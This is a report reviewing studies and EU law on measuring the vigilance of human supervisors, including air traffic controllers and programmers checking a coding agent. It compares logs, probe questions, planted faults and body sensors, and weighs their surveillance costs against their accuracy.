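*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) used a Garmin watch to take two-minute readings from 38 working controllers before and after a shift, and from 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. The controllers' average heart rate fell from 84 to 81 beats a minute over the shift. Their RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, rose from 41 to 47 milliseconds, though this could be chance. The paper's preferred explanation is that monotonous work lowered the controllers' arousal. Its other possible explanations are that they got used to the measurements, reached a sleepier time of day or relaxed because the shift was ending.

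The study combined heart rate, RMSSD, breathing rate, blood oxygen and the watch's own stress score into a single index. It scaled each from 0 (low strain) to 1 (high strain), gave more weight to those that varied more, and calculated

index = distance from the best values ÷ (distance from the best + distance from the worst)

The index fell in 68% of controllers and in 80% of the trainees' pairs of readings. The result for controllers could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The index contains less independent information than its five signals suggest, because the stress score was almost a copy of heart rate (correlation of 0.96 or higher).

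The paper calls its index a measure of risk, but treats a fall in the index as a sign of fading vigilance in monotonous work. The trainees' results don't fit this interpretation well. Trainees with a higher index tended to react more slowly, and average reactions were slightly faster after the sessions, when the index had fallen. A lower score may therefore have meant that the trainees were relaxed rather than inattentive. The paper acknowledges that the index can't cover both underload and overload, since these should push it in opposite directions. A manager would have to know which one to expect before interpreting a supervisor's score.

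### People the model has never seen

Ficarella's classifier and the controllers' EEG scores were all trained on data from the same people they were later used to assess. This makes the task easier, because a program can learn one person's resting alpha power or blinking habits. It is also reasonable in practice if the company is willing to calibrate the measure for every supervisor. Di Flumeri's calibration took 15 minutes and required the controller to become bored.

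The wearable study tested classifiers without that help. It trained five standard kinds to distinguish readings taken before work from those taken after, each time leaving one person out and testing on that person. The table shows how often a person's score moved in the expected direction, where guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Controllers | Trainees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 47% | 80% |
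| Support vector machine | 66% | 47% |
| Random forest | 66% | 80% |
| Gradient boosting | 55% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 24% | 27% |

Only random forest did well in both groups, and it failed when the researchers trained it on one group and tested it on the other. Across all five classifiers, only one of the ten such tests gave a significant result, which could easily be luck. The paper's own index, which uses a fixed formula instead of learning from examples, detected the change in both groups when its settings came from the other group. But it is easier to recognise that someone has finished work than that they have stopped paying attention.

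Some ways of testing make a classifier look even better. Sebastiani's team cut their recordings into two-second pieces that began an eighth of a second apart, so each piece shared 94% of its data with the next. If they had shuffled these pieces and used some for training and the rest for testing, nearly all the test data would also have been in the training data. They avoided this problem by testing on separate recordings.

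The labels used to classify mental states can also be misleading. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* reviews 25 classification studies. Six based their labels on task difficulty, six on people's own ratings, five on performance and seven on another body signal, and one compared different kinds of label. *A Cross-Subject Band-Power Complexity Metric for Detecting Mental Fatigue Through EEG* has the strength of testing its measure on people whose data was not used to train it. But in one dataset it labels people "vigilant" during an easy memory task and "fatigued" during a later, harder one, so a program could get every answer right by recognising the harder task, whether or not anyone was tired.

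Laboratories also control many conditions that vary at work, where supervisors drink coffee, turn to talk to colleagues and sit by windows in changing light. Al-Shargie's participants avoided caffeine, exercise and tobacco for 24 hours and took the test between 3 and 7 p.m. Sebastiani's participants sat as still as they could with gel under their electrodes, and the team still discarded an average of 18.5% of the EEG segments.

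Even without such disturbances, readings drift as gel dries, sensors warm up, and the heart slows during long periods of sitting. If researchers label the start of a session "alert" and the end "inattentive", a classifier can do well by following the drift, but a company would then learn little from it beyond how long the supervisor has been on duty. The sensors add useful information only if, among supervisors who have been on duty equally long, those with worse readings miss more planted faults.

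## Choosing between activity logs and body sensors

Before buying sensors, an organisation should check whether its ordinary logs already predict missed faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected activity logs and body-sensor data from 36 programmers while they supervised a coding agent that sometimes left faults in its work.

### Programmers and silent defects

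Each programmer had the agent write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a fault that the tests didn't detect, which the researchers call a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

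Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a Garmin watch recorded heartbeat and breathing, and software logged keystrokes, cursor movements and tests.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They saw their first-round results before the second round, and one said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". They were equally likely to do extra checks in both rounds, so the improvement probably came from better checks rather than more of them. Success also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task.

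Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying misses. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high thoroughness ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones, so a company should compare each supervisor's rating only with that person's usual rating.

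The logs distinguished catches from misses better than the sensors did:

| Measure | Defect caught | Defect missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 0.622 | 0.425 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 |
| Heartbeat and breathing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Comparing people with themselves weakens the case for the gaze measures. Among the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed one, the difference in saccades was no longer significant, and the difference in fixations reversed, with about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they caught the defect. The overall difference therefore probably reflects differences between people, since those who generally made fewer fixations may also have been better at finding defects. Treating frequent fixations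 as a warning sign would have been wrong for the typical person in this group.

Dissanayake and colleagues examined 21 measures of typing and cursor movement, and most were uninformative too. Typing speed and the distance the cursor moved did not separate catches from misses. The best sign was a lack of typing, presumably because people stop typing to read and think.

### Why catching a defect takes longer

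The difference in time on the task between people who miss a defect and people who find it may exaggerate how well a log could predict misses, because those who find the defect also have to fix it. Suppose two programmers each check the code for six minutes. The first sees nothing wrong and hands it over. The second notices the defect and spends five more minutes fixing it. The log shows 6 minutes for the first and 11 for the second, although they checked for equally long and the log could not have been used to distinguish them after six minutes.

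Time without typing has the same problem. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when participants caught the defect and 2.5 when they missed it, so most of the extra five minutes passed without typing. Participants may have spent that time reading the code or waiting while the agent repaired it. A fairer analysis would count only the time before participants first noticed the defect.

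Counting checks doesn't help much either, because most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking.

| What happened in the 43 misses | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

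In 37 of the 43 misses, a log would show that the supervisor did more than the minimum, but a check was useful only if it could expose the defect. In the billing task, a supervisor could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by entering a cancelled charge. The researchers had to read the participants' messages and test inputs to tell the two kinds of check apart, and a second reader agreed with the first on 75% of a sample. They also knew where the defect was, which a company knows only when it has planted one.

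### What the smartwatch result leaves open

The study is weak evidence against body sensors in general. The watch measured heartbeat and breathing, not eyelids or brain activity, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The researchers averaged the readings over whole tasks, which could hide a lapse of a few seconds.

The tasks were also short and kept participants busy, so they had little chance to become drowsy, and drowsiness is what sensors detect best. Someone who reruns an unhelpful example may be wide awake, so even a perfect drowsiness detector would not catch that mistake. The watch readings showed arousal falling gradually over the session, which the researchers attribute to people settling into the study. A study of people watching an agent for three hours at night might find that sensors predict misses better than logs do.

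### Are logs enough?

The argument for doing without sensors has three premises:

1. Logs predict missed faults at least as well as sensors do.
2. Sensors intrude more on the people they measure.
3. Every supervisor leaves an informative log.

The 36-programmer study supports the claim about prediction for people who review code, although some of the logs' advantage may come from time spent on repairs. The study doesn't support the claim for sleepiness. Eyelid closure closely tracked lapses in people who stayed awake for 42 hours, but an approval log shows sleepiness only if being sleepy changes how people answer.

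Body sensors usually intrude more than activity logs, but the difference depends on what the employer keeps and who can see it. Conklin and colleagues point out that electrodes and eye trackers raise problems of consent, hygiene and recalibration whenever a new person comes on watch. Logs can also intrude. Dissanayake's team recorded participants' screens and every keystroke, which in a real job could include private messages. A camera that calculates eyelid closure and immediately deletes the images may reveal less about a person than a permanent record of what they typed.

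The weakest claim is that every supervisor leaves an informative log. It holds for people who approve requests and partly for those who review finished work, but fails when an agent runs for hours without requesting input. A supervisor who steps in twice during an eight-hour shift leaves only two log entries.

The Uber test car, for example, was driving itself, so a record of the operator's steering and braking would have shown nothing unusual before the emergency, but the camera showed her looking down.

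Probe questions are another way to check attention. At unpredictable moments, the software asks something that a person following the work should know, such as which folder the agent changed last. This creates a log where there was none, and it tests knowledge of the work rather than the direction of the eyes. But each question interrupts the supervisor and covers only one moment. Suppose questions arrive at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one falls within a ten-minute lapse is

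1 − e^(−10/30) = 28%

Asking every ten minutes on average raises the chance to 63%, but it means 48 questions in an eight-hour shift instead of 16. An eye camera takes readings continuously without interrupting anyone.

A company can reasonably start with logs and planted faults when people approve or review an AI system's work. When they only monitor it passively, the company should try occasional probe questions, and consider an eye camera if they work at night or a brief lapse could kill someone. It should test either method against planted faults before relying on it.

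### The measures compared

The table's ratings of cost, intrusion and ease of gaming are judgements, and they depend on how an employer sets up each measure.

| Measure | State captured | Warning time | Cost | Intrusion | Ease of gaming | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults | No particular state; shows whether the person catches faults | Weeks, for one person | Moderate | Low | Hard, if the faults are realistic | Too few cases to judge one afternoon |
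| Response and review time | Whether there was time to read | Seconds, before the agent acts | Very low | Low | Easy: wait before clicking | Slow answers have many causes |
| Task switching | Neglect of a particular agent | Minutes | Low | Moderate | Easy: open each window in turn | The same count can be good or bad |
| Arrival rate of requests | Demand on the person | Minutes to hours | Very low | Very low | Hard | Doesn't show tiredness or boredom |
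| Time on station | Length of exposure | Hours | Very low | Low | Hard, apart from brief logouts | Ignores sleep and individual differences |
| Workload ratings | How hard the work feels | None; the rating comes afterwards | Low | Low | Easy | Only loosely related to performance |
| Probe questions | Knowledge of the current work | Immediate, if one falls in a lapse | Low | Moderate | Hard, if the questions are specific | Cover few moments |
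| Eye camera | Sleepiness, eyes off the screen | Seconds to a minute after a lapse starts | Moderate | High | Moderate: stare at the screen | Can't detect a wandering mind |
| EEG | Drowsiness, large changes in load | Seconds to minutes | High | Very high | Hard | Confuses different states |
| Heart monitor | General arousal | Minutes | Low to moderate | High | Hard | Posture, caffeine and emotion also affect it |

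A sensible approach combines easily collected measures, which indicate when to look more closely, with planted faults, which test whether those measures are worth keeping.

### What surveillance does to the people under it

Measuring supervisors can change the state it is meant to detect. In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled 70 samples in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work. Monitored workers reported slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), and showed slightly more behaviour that harmed their employer (0.09). Their performance was no better (−0.01). Another meta-analysis that year, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, also found more stress and no improvement in performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive.

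These average effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. The averages also cover many kinds of jobs and monitoring, so they can't show how a night-shift supervisor would react to an eye camera. But they are a good reason to doubt that people supervise better simply because they know they are being monitored.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review times and planting errors, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). A supervisor who fears the eye camera may keep staring at the screen instead of looking away to think.

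A further problem with body sensors is that stress affects the heart, so if wearing a monitor makes someone anxious, the readings will partly reflect that anxiety. An employer could reduce both problems by showing the readings to the supervisor first, deleting the raw data quickly and keeping the results out of pay and promotion decisions. Supervisors would then have less to lose by admitting that they need a break.

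### What EU law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except where the use is "intended for medical or safety reasons" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The European Commission explains how it reads the ban in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, but the guidelines are not binding (Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, *Prohibited practices*).

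The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, but the guidelines interpret that term broadly to include eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and even the way a person types.

Attention and boredom are harder to classify. The guidelines mention monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition, and they say that a school may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention. Yet a school may track where students look during an online exam, provided that it doesn't infer their emotions. Applied to supervisors, this reasoning suggests the following:

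| System | Likely position under the ban |
| --- | --- |
| A camera measures eyelid closure to detect fatigue | Outside it |
| A camera records whether the supervisor's eyes are on the screen | Outside it, if the system infers no emotion |
| A camera labels the supervisor bored or uninterested | Inside it, unless the safety exception applies |
| Software infers frustration from typing rhythm | Inside it, unless the safety exception applies |
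| A log flags a long plan that someone approved in five seconds | Outside it |

An employer could therefore use a camera to detect Ana's exhaustion but probably not Ben's indifference. The European Commission says that the exception should be read narrowly and doesn't extend to general wellbeing. A railway would have a stronger claim to the exception than a company whose agents edit sales reports. Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover still count as high-risk.

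Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't require employers to measure overseers' attention, and it doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers. Many coding agents will fall outside both groups. But the listed uses include AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so software that scores supervisors could itself be high-risk and need human oversight.

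The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, and the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves it unaffected. The GDPR gives special protection to information that reveals a person's health, which can include a heart or brain recording that an employer uses to judge someone's condition. The employer may process such information only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or an occupational-health assessment. Consent is an unreliable ground at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Biometric data get the same special protection only when the employer uses them to identify someone, a condition that is not part of the AI Act's definition of biometric data. An approval log that names a supervisor is also personal data, so the employer needs a lawful reason to keep it and must tell the supervisor about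 it.

EU law goes further for vehicles and has, since 2022, been phasing in a requirement that new cars, vans, lorries and buses monitor drivers and warn those who are drowsy and, later, those who are distracted. The same law limits what data the systems may keep and bars them from passing it to third parties. The systems warn the driver instead of reporting to an employer, which is also a good model for monitoring people who supervise agents.

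### Matching the remedy to the error rate

How accurate a measure needs to be depends on what the employer does with it. Let p be the share of alarms that are correct, B the benefit of acting when the supervisor really has lapsed, and C the cost of acting when they haven't. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table gives made-up values for B and C in minutes of work.

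| Remedy | Benefit if the alarm is correct | Cost if it is false | Share of alarms that must be correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer a break | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| Slow the flow of requests | 40 | 15 | 27% |
| Add a second reviewer | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| Remove the person from duty for the day | 60 | 540 | 90% |

About 17% of the alarms from the lapse detector in the earlier example were correct. With these values, that is enough to justify offering a break, but not a stronger response. But the detector raised about 110 alarms a shift, and reading an offer for each, at two minutes apiece, would take more than three and a half hours. The company would have to limit the offers, perhaps to one an hour.

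A second, different kind of evidence can justify a stronger response. Suppose the software shows a probe question after each alarm, and that supervisors whose attention has lapsed get it wrong 70% of the time and attentive ones 10%. A wrong answer then raises the probability of a lapse from 17% to about 60%, because it is seven times as likely from someone who has lapsed. That would justify slowing the requests or adding a reviewer, but not sending the supervisor home. The calculation assumes that errors in the alarm and errors in the probe question are independent.

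The more harm a lapse could do, the smaller the share of alarms that must be correct to justify removing someone. If a lapse could cause a train crash and preventing it were worth 6,000 minutes instead of 60, removing someone for the day would be worthwhile even if only 8% of alarms were correct. Those removed should be paid for the day and have no mark on their record, because most of them would have done nothing wrong. Permanent removal does much more harm and needs far better evidence.

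Planted faults need the same care. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. A supervisor who usually catches 80% of planted faults will miss about one in five even when nothing has changed, so a single miss may justify a break, but retraining should depend on a longer record.

The best remedy also depends on the defect. If each reviewer independently had a 75% chance of catching a defect, as in the billing task, adding a second reviewer would raise the combined chance to 94%. In the hardest task, where only 8% succeeded, a second reviewer would raise it to only 15%. Better tests or a more expert reviewer would help more there. Beginners succeeded in only 17% of their silent-defect tasks, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

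Warning the supervisor may work only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. A warning may also do little for people who already know they aren't checking. In interviews before the experiment, some users of AI tools said they had noticed their inattention only after something went wrong, but one who was aware of it at the time called it "more of a discipline problem".
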